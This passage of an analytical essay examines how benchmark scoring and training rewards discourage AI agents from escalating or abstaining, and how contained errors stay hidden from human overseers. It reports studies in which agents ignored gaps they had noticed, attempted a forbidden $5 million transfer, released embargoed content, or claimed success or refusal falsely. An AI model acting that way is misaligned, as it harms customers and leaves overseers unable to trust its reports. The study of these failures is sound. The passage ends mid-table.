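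The reply is much stronger when the front layer is a language model that decides as it works whether to ask. There is no threshold to inspect, and the model's tendency to ask or carry on comes largely from its training, in which the firm using it often had no part. Unlike a scorecard, which affects staff while it is in force, a training reward shapes what the model does afterwards, including at firms that have never set a containment target. Such a firm could end up with a model that behaves as if it had been given one. Whether this happens depends on what developers reward and how models respond.

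### Scores that count only finished tasks

Most tests of language models give no credit for asking. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show how this rewards guessing. Under binary grading, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know" or a request for clarification, earns 0. If the best available guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, which beats admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a student who bluffs in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing.

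The result also follows from the threshold rule. Binary grading takes away one point for a wrong answer and one for asking, so it treats a person's time as costing as much as an error. With c_l equal to c_w, the threshold is 1 - 1 = 0, and no case is uncertain enough to escalate. This is an implicit containment target of 100 per cent. A binary benchmark would therefore rank the example firm's policy of escalating nothing above the cheaper policy of escalating every hard case.

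Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, a test of software repair in which a patch either passes the unit tests or fails. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a made-up fact.

Tests of agents often work the same way. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that under most current scoring, guessing a missing detail earns at least as much credit as asking for it. An agent that stops to check something can run out of its allotted steps and get no credit, even if the check was sensible. The paper also cites the evaluation project HAL's observation that graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to continue and to one that leaks a user's credit card. A firm loses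 a few minutes of somebody's time when an agent declines, but a leak could cost it a great deal of money.

The test closest to a call centre is τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. According to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), the agent passes if the firm's records end up in the right state and the customer has received the required information. If the right state includes a refund, an agent that leaves the refund to a colleague fails, even if it had good reason to be unsure. Such a test can reward restraint only in tasks where the correct outcome is to leave the records unchanged.

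Outcome scoring penalises handing over a case more than asking a question. An agent that hands over the whole case usually scores zero because it hasn't finished the task, whereas one that asks a question can still finish if somebody answers. If the test includes a simulated user who replies, and the question doesn't use up a step the agent needs, asking raises the expected score from the agent's chance of success when guessing to its chance after a reply. If nobody replies, asking gains nothing and may waste a step. Kalai and colleagues' result therefore applies fully to handovers, but applies to questions only when the test has nobody to answer them or gives no credit for what the agent does next.

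*Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) provides direct evidence that a leaderboard score can rise while judgement about when to ask for information gets worse. The paper audits BFCL, a public leaderboard for models that use tools. Some of BFCL's tasks include a turn that lacks necessary information, where the reference solution takes no action, and each has a twin with the information filled in. Comparing the two shows whether a model can distinguish turns that supply enough information from turns that don't. Adding one line to the prompt raised the official score but also moved behaviour towards what the task definition rules out. This is metric manipulation in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense.

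Developers could ignore leaderboards, though, since a leaderboard score is not itself a training reward. Kalai and colleagues' claim that models guess because leaderboards favour guessing assumes that developers train their models to score well. That is plausible, since developers advertise these scores, but the paper's proof cannot establish it. The link is more direct where developers train on tasks that a computer can check, because the reward is often the same 1 or 0 that a leaderboard would give. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, says that this standard binary reward teaches a model nothing about when to abstain.

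*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) attempts to measure how well agents ask for clarification. Its software and database tasks contain planted gaps, which people checked for realism. The gaps emerge as the agent works, so it cannot find them all by reading the instructions carefully. Ordinary coding benchmarks supply complete specifications, so they cannot distinguish an agent that would ask about an unclear requirement from one that would guess.

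The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines precision, the share of an agent's questions that address a real gap, with recall, the share of the gaps that it asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps. An agent that asks four questions and finds three of the gaps has a precision and recall of 0.75, so it scores 0.75. An agent that asks 40 questions and finds all four has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.1, so it scores 0.18. An agent that never asks scores zero. Without the precision term, the measure would reward an agent for asking about everything.

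### What training for correct answers does to abstention

If a training reward can act as a containment target, models should become less likely to decline a question after training that rewards only correct answers. Researchers call declining "abstention", which includes saying "I don't know", explaining what information is missing and asking for it. Abstaining isn't the same as escalating, since there may be nobody to receive the case, but a model that never abstains won't escalate on its own initiative either.

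Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Every problem in the standard training run had an answer, so that reply never earned a reward. The models' rate of refusing unanswerable questions fell, in some cases by more than 80 per cent. Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10 per cent of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward.

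| Model | Refused unanswerable maths: standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions: standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

The three larger models went from almost never refusing unanswerable problems to refusing them most of the time, and what they learned from maths carried over to factual questions. Accuracy on answerable problems fell only a little, by five points or less on four of the five tests and by 3 to 10 points on the fifth, which has only 40 problems. The smallest model hardly changed on maths, perhaps because it could not tell which problems were unanswerable.

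This is the closest parallel to the bank's scorecard. The models had no bonus to lose, yet they stopped declining to answer once this was no longer rewarded. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the second training run both rewarded refusals and included unanswerable problems that were absent from the first. Some of the recovery may have come from practice at recognising such problems.

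Other evidence points to the training data as well as the reward. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the versions they were built from, including on maths and science, where the extra training had made them more accurate. Making models bigger had almost no effect on abstention.

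Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the last stage, which rewards answers that a computer can check. But on questions with missing context, it had already dropped sharply during the first stage, when the model learns from example answers. The researchers suggest that those examples included few questions with missing information. A model can evidently learn not to ask, without any reward, by imitating answers to questions that needed no clarification.

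The effect is not inevitable, either. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the model should go ahead in one and stop or ask in the other. In one pair, an agent has to write a briefing from an approved policy document, and in the altered version the file is dated 2024 while the official register gives the date as 2025. On average, the models did the right thing in 80.6 per cent of the tasks where they should act and 59.1 per cent of those where they should not.

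Claude Opus 4.7 was the one exception to this pattern, scoring 76.5 per cent when it should act and 79.0 per cent when it should stop. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest gap, at 91.7 and 43.6 per cent. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than older ones, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping. All these developers face much the same public benchmarks, so the benchmarks alone cannot explain the differences. Developers evidently have some control over whether their models learn to stop.

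The same tests raise a concern about irreversible actions. Under the threshold rule, an agent should escalate more readily when an error would do more harm. Yet Liu and colleagues found that models stopped correctly less often in tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5 per cent), than in tasks that only called for a report (61.8 per cent). Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer that they should have refused, and it failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. Giving the same reward for every finished task could produce this pattern, since a bad payment would be treated no differently from a bad report, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

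### Overlooking a gap and ignoring it

An agent may fail to ask because it overlooked the gap, or because it noticed the gap and carried on anyway. Training scores that don't reward asking could cause either failure. A model that is never rewarded for finding a gap may stop looking for gaps, or it may keep finding them and learn to guess.

The simplest way to separate overlooking from ignoring is to ask a model about a case directly, then see how it handles that case. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models this way on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous. But even the models that asked most often sought clarification on only about 5 per cent when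 the task was to answer. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

These figures overstate how well the models could recognise ambiguity. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements came from a general tendency to use that label. The models were also fairly old, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and the prompt included an instruction to answer, which many people would take as a request for a best guess.

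A model that can spot an ambiguity when asked about it may still overlook it when answering. The reasoning it writes before answering shows more directly whether it noticed. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a language model to check whether this reasoning mentioned that information was missing, then recorded whether the final answer abstained. People who checked 200 of the abstaining answers found that every one had mentioned the gap, so the published rates for two open models can be split by subtraction into three outcomes: the model didn't mention the gap, mentioned it but answered anyway, or mentioned it and abstained. In the table, the ordinary reward credits a model for abstaining when information is missing and for answering correctly when it isn't.

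| Model and training | Mentioned the gap and abstained | Mentioned the gap and answered anyway | Never mentioned the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, before | 18.6% | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, ordinary reward | 52.7% | 12.0% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, judgement first | 88.5% | 0.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, before | 21.1% | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking, ordinary reward | 63.6% | 5.8% | 30.6% |
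| Qwen3-Thinking, judgement first | 72.4% | 0.5% | 27.1% |

Before the extra training, the models failed in both ways. They overlooked the missing information in about two-thirds of DeepSeek's failures and three-fifths of Qwen's, and in the rest they wrote that something was missing but answered anyway. Rewarding abstention reduced both kinds of failure. In the "judgement first" rows, the models also had to state whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it wasn't. They then almost never ignored a gap they had found, but Qwen still overlooked more than a quarter of the gaps. The models also became somewhat too cautious, answering 92 to 95 per cent of the answerable questions instead of all of them.

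Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what a model has detected. A model may detect a gap without writing it down, in which case the last column is too high. It may also mention a gap as one doubt among many and have good reason to dismiss it. But the pattern appears in more than one study. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that, on questions they should have declined, models usually identified missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going, often by trying again to solve the problem. The prompt had told them that information might be missing and to stop as soon as they found that it was. They still abstained less reliably than the human volunteers who took a similar test.

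For agents that use tools, the evidence points more towards ignoring problems than failing to notice them. In some of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the agent can discover the problem only by looking something up. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent had already received the information that should have stopped it. That figure is an upper limit on ignoring, since an agent can receive information without taking it in. But in some cases the agent clearly had taken it in. GPT-5.4, for example, repeated a label saying that a document was confidential and embargoed, and then produced the protected content.

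Code agents show both kinds of failure too. According to *ClarEval* (2026), their most common mistake with an ambiguous request, when they have only one turn, is to ignore the ambiguity and write code for the most likely meaning. An agent asked to "clean up" data may delete every row with a missing value. Other agents state an assumption, such as that the data is already sorted, and carry on. This second mistake is less harmful if the user reads the assumption, because they can then object to it.

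A containment rate would also count some agent failures as successes, because they would not reach a person as an escalation. Liu and colleagues examined tasks in which agents should have stopped, and sorted them by what the agents did and said. In 19.7 per cent of these tasks, the agent neither held back nor raised the problem. In another 17.8 per cent, it held back from the harmful action but told nobody why. In 2.6 per cent, it took the action and then claimed to have declined.

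### An experiment that would isolate the effect of scoring

There is good evidence, at least from tests, for both overlooking and ignoring. The evidence that scoring is an underlying cause is also fairly strong for the small open models that researchers have retrained. For the large commercial models that firms use as front layers, this is an inference, because outsiders cannot see what their developers rewarded.

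One study, *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), comes close to testing how scoring affects an agent's questions to its user. Li and colleagues trained a model to answer questions about financial tables. Some of the questions were ambiguous, for instance because they left out the year, and the model could ask a simulated user a question before answering. The study compared four rewards, all of which gave credit for a good final answer. Some also gave credit for questions whose replies made the right answer more likely, and some added a bonus for asking when the original question was ambiguous, with an equal penalty for failing to ask then or for asking when it was clear.

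| Reward | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear | Quality of answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and useful questions | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and asking at the right time | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The first row shows that rewarding finished work may not be enough to teach a model to ask, but it doesn't prove that such a reward suppresses asking. Asking carried no penalty in that condition, and the versions that asked more gave better answers, so the reward for final answers probably favoured asking already. More likely, the model didn't learn to ask because it started out never asking at all. This kind of training strengthens behaviour that the model happens to try, so a model that hardly ever asks has few chances to learn that asking increases its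 reward.

Li and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance. The bonus led to unnecessary questions. About 16 per cent of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous, and at that rate, roughly six in ten of the questions asked by the version with all three rewards were unnecessary.

A cleaner experiment would start with a model that already escalates some cases, so that training could raise or lower the rate. Researchers would train several copies on identical cases, including some that the model should escalate, and vary only the credit for escalating. A correct decision would earn 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an escalation e points. A copy would then score best by keeping a case when its probability of deciding correctly, p, is greater than e, which makes e the escalation threshold. Setting e to 0 reproduces a benchmark that counts only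 finished tasks, and setting it to 0.8 reproduces the example firm's costs. A middle value such as 0.4 would show whether the effect grows steadily as the credit shrinks. Each value of e would need several training runs.

The researchers would then give every copy the same new cases and measure whether it can say that a case needs a person when asked directly, whether its reasoning mentions the problem while it works, and whether it escalates. If the copies trained with e = 0 still recognise the problem but escalate less often than the others, they have learned from their scoring to ignore it. If they also recognise it less often, the scoring has made them worse at noticing, which would be harder to fix with an instruction to escalate. If all the copies escalate equally often, the comparison with the bank's staff fails, and the low rates in other tests must come from something else, such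 as training examples that never required escalation.

In a last test, researchers would tell the copies trained with e = 0 that escalating is now welcome and no longer counts against them. Bank staff would probably change their behaviour if managers dropped the penalty, since the penalty was the reason for it. If the copies still kept cases instead of escalating them, a firm could not undo the effect of a bad training target by removing its own containment target.

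## Which cases humans see when escalations are filtered

A containment target keeps cases from people and so limits what they can learn about the front layer. A worker who takes over a case usually finds out what the right answer was, but often nobody does if the front layer keeps it. Staff therefore judge the AI from cases selected by the AI or by a rule attached to it.

A short formula locates the gap:

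overall error rate = escalated share × error rate among escalated cases + contained share × error rate among contained cases

An error on an escalated case here means one the AI would have made if it had kept the case. Staff can count these errors only if the AI records its proposed answer before handing the case over. They can then measure every term in the formula except the error rate among contained cases.

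At the example firm, a 97 per cent containment target leaves 300 escalations, and the AI would have got 120 of them wrong. From these figures alone, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 1.2 per cent (if every contained case is right) to 98.2 per cent (if every one is wrong). The true rate is 4.9 per cent. The width of the range always equals the containment rate, so higher containment widens it. The upper end is implausible, but ruling it out requires information from outside the escalated cases.

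### Bail hearings, biopsies and apples

Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, after Lakkaraju and colleagues' *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Their example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. A program tested on released defendants may therefore do much worse on detained ones. Judges may also have acted on unrecorded details, such as a defendant's manner in court.

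The paper's solution, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge and removes those the program rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to appear with how many of the stricter judge's releases did. A firm could do something similar if it had run two front layers on similar cases and one had escalated more often, but not if it had run only one.

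Doctors met a closely related problem earlier, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes, and named it verification bias. Patients with a positive test usually go on to a definitive one, such as a biopsy, and most patients with a negative test don't. Begg and Greenes (1983) devised a correction, which Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate with an invented screening programme:

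| Imaging result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Cancers expected if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, imaging detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent. The correction scales each row up to its full size, which lowers sensitivity to 67 of 117, or 57 per cent. This result depends heavily on a few patients. If the 40 biopsies in the second row had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87 per cent.

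For a front layer, an escalation is the positive test, and sensitivity is the share of the AI's would-be errors that it escalates. At the example firm this is 120 out of 490, or about a quarter. But if staff check only escalated cases, every error they know about was escalated, so they will measure a sensitivity of 100 per cent whatever the true figure is. The correction cannot fix this, because it requires some checked cases that were not escalated.

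Filtering leaves some measures unaffected. In *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011), de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues explain that a test's predictive values stay accurate if its result alone decides who gets checked. The firm can therefore trust its finding that 40 per cent of escalations prevented an error.

Many firms do check contained cases, but with a weaker check, such as whether the customer came back within a week. de Groot and colleagues describe the same shortcut in a study of a quick test for ruling out elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were due an X-ray, while those with a negative result were due a phone call 7 to 10 days later. However, 181 patients with a negative result were X-rayed anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were right fell below the required 97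 per cent. Waiting for customers to return is an even weaker check, since nobody phones them.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000) added a learner that tries to improve as it goes. In their "apple tasting" problem, the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. This is harder than ordinary trial and error, such as playing slot machines, where the gambler sees what the chosen machine pays. In apple tasting, the learner may not observe its own mistakes, as *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) points out. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) applies the idea to a decision much like escalation. The learner consults an expert only when a classifier predicts that the expert would disagree with a rule of thumb, so it never finds out whether its predictions of agreement were wrong.

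Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, show how missing feedback affects the number of mistakes a learner makes when some rule available to it gets every case right. With full feedback, the expected number of mistakes either stops growing or grows in proportion to the number of cases. With apple tasting, it grows with the square root of the number of cases on some problems. On those problems, a learner that could have stopped making mistakes with full feedback instead makes about ten times as many over a million cases as over 10,000.

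### Errors that confidence, persistence and cost hide

The rule for escalating cases determines which errors people don't see. If a front layer escalates only when its confidence is low, people don't see the errors it makes with high confidence. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, trace such errors to cases that differ from the training data, and argue that finding them takes outside input because the model can't detect them itself. Overconfidence makes these errors more common. *Act or Escalate?* found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition.

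In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors a confidence filter would hide when AI models judge which of two answers is better. JEV is a cheap service that returns only a verdict and probabilities. The table gives the share of each model's errors made with confidence of 0.9 or more, on a test of ordinary preferences (RewardBench) and a harder test of correctness (JudgeBench).

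| Model | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

Filtering can hide a large share of cases from humans without hiding many errors. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 got 2.0 per cent of its confident verdicts wrong, compared with 6.5 per cent for JEV. Having a second AI check the confident verdicts may not reveal much. JEV was completely certain on 2,332 items across three tests and was marked wrong on about 50 of them. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items. Some of the 50 or so apparent errors are probably mistakes in the tests' answer keys.

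When customers have to insist on a person to reach one, humans instead miss the cases of customers who don't insist. Suppose customers at the example firm insist in 500 of the 1,000 hard cases. The firm's target allows 300 escalations, and all of them come from those 500 cases.

| Cases | Total | Escalated | Kept | Errors among kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, customer insists | 500 | 300 | 200 | 80 |
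| Hard, customer doesn't insist | 500 | 0 | 500 | 200 |
| Routine | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 90 |

Staff see none of the 200 errors in the second row. For example, if the AI misreads customers who write in a second language, and those customers rarely insist on reaching a human, staff will not find out about the problem.

Figures from American health insurance show how often people persist after a denial, although both people and software make the first decisions there. Private Medicare Advantage plans require advance approval for many treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year. Only 11.5 per cent of the denials were appealed, but insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those. A later KFF brief, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into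 Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, puts the reversal rate at 67 per cent.

Most denials appear to be correct. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated that 13 per cent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, based on expert review of a random sample of 250 denials from one week in June 2019. Over 80 per cent of appeals succeeded that year, so treating appealed denials as typical would have overstated the error rate about sixfold.

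Counting only successful appeals underestimates the number of wrong denials. In 2019 patients or their doctors appealed 7.5 per cent of denials, which works out to about 6 reversals for every 100 denials, compared with 13 wrong denials. If the two sets of figures are comparable, at least half of the wrong denials went unchallenged. A reversal doesn't prove that the denial was wrong, since the appeal may supply documents that the request lacked. An insurer may also give in to keep a case from an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would hurt the plan's ratings, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). Some of the 6 reversals may therefore not have corrected real errors, in which case even more of the 13 wrong denials went unchallenged.

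In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu model a firm whose first-level staff are allowed to pay out only limited sums, so a customer who wants more has to go to the trouble of reaching a manager. This hassle deters illegitimate claims, but also valid claims that are less severe, and it can increase the firm's profit. Their 2019 summary for general readers, *Why is customer service so bad?*, warns that women, African Americans and Latinos may find the process more of a hassle, and so escalate less and receive less.

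A front layer could also filter by cost directly. If the firm owes a customer a $200 refund, passing the case to a person costs $8 in labour, or $208 if the firm counts the refund as a cost of escalating. Because $208 is far above the $40 cost of an error, the front layer would never escalate the case. People would see small disputes and miss the ones in which the firm owes the most. Some filtering by cost is legitimate. If a review takes $20 of a person's time, the threshold drops to 0.5, and the firm does best to leave even a hard case with the front layer. Staff therefore see too few of the cases that take longest to review, even with a sensible threshold.

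In practice, several filters work at once. Wang and colleagues sorted 11,069 Taobao chats that the AI handled under supervision. The algorithm escalated 44.1 per cent because the issue was beyond the AI and 8.6 per cent because the customer was frustrated. Supervisors took over another 12.3 per cent on their own judgement, and 35.0 per cent never reached a person. Customers rated the chats that never reached a person 0.858 points lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats that people had handled throughout. A manager who looked only at the most common kind of escalation, where the issue was beyond the AI, would have seen no drop in quality. Wang and colleagues think the lower ratings reflect how the AI communicates rather than unsolved problems, because these customers were no more likely to come back.

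### Two systems with identical escalations

Suppose the example firm is choosing between two front layers, A and B. Both escalate the same 300 cases, and both would have got the same 120 of them wrong. They differ only on the 500 hard cases whose customers don't insist. A gets 40 per cent of those wrong, as before, and B gets 70 per cent.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Containment rate | 97% | 97% |
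| Escalations | 300 | 300 |
| AI wrong on escalated cases | 120 | 120 |
| Errors among contained cases | 370 | 520 |
| Cost of those errors | $14,800 | $20,800 |

Any calculation that uses only the escalated cases gives the same answer for A and B, so it cannot be right about both. Collecting more months of data or studying each case more carefully does not change this. Staff can use the escalated cases to work out how often the AI fails on them, which escalations were unnecessary and how well people deal with them. But they still cannot tell how many errors the front layer does not escalate, what share of all its errors it does escalate, or whether some kind of error occurs only among contained cases.

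A small fraud-detection test came close to this situation. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an AI agent investigated 60 cases, and a rule escalated a case to a person if the agent contradicted a confident verdict from a separate classifier or asked for help. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent was wrong about both. To someone who saw only those two cases, the rule would look perfect, but the agent was also wrong about 19 of the other 58. The researchers knew this only because they had the right answers for all 60.

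### Assumptions that would allow a correction

Separating A from B requires a further assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates from two assumptions. The first is that people observe a random selection of the cases that share the same recorded features. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. A firm could then apply the error rate for each kind of escalated case to contained cases of the same kind. If the selection depends on unrecorded information, the data give only a range.

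Software has an advantage over a judge here because a firm can log everything its front layer received and the confidence it calculated. But a strict threshold rules out overlap. If the front layer escalates every case it rates below 0.8 and no others, people never see a case rated 0.9. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections for biased samples often fail with selective labels even when the records are complete.

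Persistence causes the opposite difficulty. Some customers probably insist whatever their problem is, so overlap may hold, but the log won't include how much patience or free time a customer has. If the customers who insist are also the ones who can spot a wrong answer, scaling up from their cases will overstate the errors among the rest, as it would with the Medicare appeals. De Groot and colleagues point out that there is no way to test from the data at hand whether unrecorded information played a part.

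A firm could instead assume that errors become steadily rarer as confidence rises, and extend the trend from the cases people see to those they don't. JEV's accuracy rose with its confidence, from 55 per cent when confidence was below 0.6 to 98 per cent when it was certain. But 7.9 per cent of its confident verdicts were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5 per cent when the better answer was. A firm that extended the trend from JEV's uncertain verdicts would miss this difference. A firm that checks a random sample of contained cases doesn't need any of these assumptions.

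### Retraining on the cases people saw

The gaps can become permanent when a firm uses escalated cases to improve the system. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano, 2020) proves that a model that updates only on the cases it selected for observation may never correct itself. In the proof, one case in ten belongs to a type that has nothing in common with the others, so the model can learn about it only by observing it. The type is barely worth observing, and an unlucky starting sample can make it seem not quite worth observing. The model then stops observing it and never gets the outcomes that would change its estimate, so the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

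The same could happen with a pilot of ten cases at the example firm. Suppose the AI gets a certain type of case right 70 per cent of the time, which is below the 80 per cent threshold, so people should handle it. There is still a 38 per cent chance that the AI gets at least eight of the ten right. If it does, the firm leaves these cases to the front layer, loses $4 on each, and sees no more of them. The firm would correct the opposite mistake. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time but gets only seven of its ten pilot cases right, people receive the next hundred, see that the AI would have got about 90 right, and stop asking for them.

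Retraining can entrench an imbalance even while it improves the system. Say the firm retrains its AI on the 300 escalated cases, and its error rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent for customers who insist but stays at 40 per cent for those who don't. In the cases staff see, the AI is now right nine times in ten, so the manager sets the front layer to keep every hard case. Total costs fall from $17,200 to $13,600 a month, which looks like a success. Passing on the 500 hard cases from quiet customers would cut costs to $9,600, but staff no longer receive any escalations that could reveal this.

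The data for resetting a threshold are one-sided in the same way. *Sayer* (2021) describes a Microsoft Azure system that waits for unresponsive machines before giving up on them. If it never waits more than three minutes, its data cannot show what would have happened after five. A front layer that escalates cases scoring below 0.8 likewise provides evidence on whether 0.7 would be enough, but not on whether the firm needs 0.9. *Sayer* adds that full feedback is rare and typically comes from the cautious settings of an initial deployment, so firms have good reason to keep those early records. Trials of a replacement have the same limit because, as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains, the test data come from the system the firm wants to improve. A vendor that tests its bot on the 300 escalated cases learns only how well it serves customers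 who insist on escalation.

The loop isn't always harmful. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filtering in which learning from whatever the filter observed worked better than Helmbold's method of observing some extra cases at random. Jiang and colleagues' own method allows for uncertainty by observing any case whose value might plausibly be above the cutoff. With only ten pilot cases, a front layer using this method would keep sending the doubtful type to people until it had observed enough cases of that type.

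### Triage is meant to select

One objection is that triage is always selective and is meant to send people the hard cases. A hospital that gave everyone a biopsy would have unbiased figures, but it would injure many people needlessly. The example firm's best policy likewise sends people every hard case and no routine ones, so the cases they see are highly unrepresentative.

The objection is right that a biased view is not a fault in itself. But triage is justified only if the cases it keeps back are safe to keep, and the escalated cases don't show whether they are. Under both the best policy and the 97 per cent target, staff see only hard cases and find that the AI would have got 40 per cent of them wrong. The escalations look the same apart from their number, even though the target leaves another 700 hard cases with the front layer.

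## How hidden failures weaken the exception signal

At the example firm, the most obvious difference is that people receive 300 escalations a month under the 97 per cent target and 1,000 under the best policy. The exception signal is what overseers learn about the system from the number, kind and content of the escalations that reach them. A sudden rise in the number may be the first hint that the refund system has broken, and overseers usually take a fall as good news. The signal weakens when failures stop producing escalations, because a low count can then mean either that little went wrong or that the front layer passed little on.

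### How a failure leaves the record

Suppose a customer asks for a refund the firm owes her, and the bot wrongly says the deadline has passed. This is a silent failure, a contained error that the firm doesn't record as an error. What she does next determines what the firm can find out later.

| What the customer does | Entry in the front layer's log | Where the failure might still turn up |
|---|---|---|
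| Gives up | A session that ended without escalation | Among closed accounts, months later, with no link to the chat |
| Accepts the wrong answer | A resolved case, perhaps with a good rating | Nowhere, unless somebody checks the answer |
| Phones or visits a branch | A contained case | In another system, as a new case |

The firm has the best chance of finding the failure if she phones, because it then has records of both the chat and the call. To link them, it needs a shared customer number and a way to tell that both concern the same refund. Otherwise the phone team sees extra calls it cannot explain, while the chat team reports good results. If she believes the bot, a satisfaction survey may count her as satisfied.

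*Done Is Not Correct* (2026), a study of AI agents that design mechanical parts, turns the idea into a formula:

silent-failure rate = Pr(the output is valid, the agent claims to have finished, and the output fails a check)

The first two conditions exclude failures that somebody would notice anyway, such as a broken file or an agent that admits it is stuck. If every contained case at the example firm counts as a claim to have finished, the silent-failure rate is 0.9 per cent when people get every hard case and 3.7 per cent under the 97 per cent target. The study also reports claim precision, the share of such claims that are true. At the firm, claim precision falls from 99.0 to 96.2 per cent, which may not alarm anybody even though the number of errors has quadrupled. Both measures need a check that doesn't rely on the agent, which most contained cases never get.

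### Agents that report success

The claim that a case is finished often comes from the AI agent itself. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes how such a claim can hide a failure when the agent stops before the task is done, but the software reports no error and the run takes no longer than usual.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. Of 9,876 runs by eight families of models, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. In a "false success", the agent claimed to have done something, such as issuing a refund, when the records showed otherwise. In an "honest failure", it admitted it couldn't finish, asked whether to go ahead, or transferred the customer to a person. The last column of the table gives the honest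 failures per 100 runs, calculated from the published shares.

| Domain | Runs that failed | Share of failures claimed as successes | Honest failures per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
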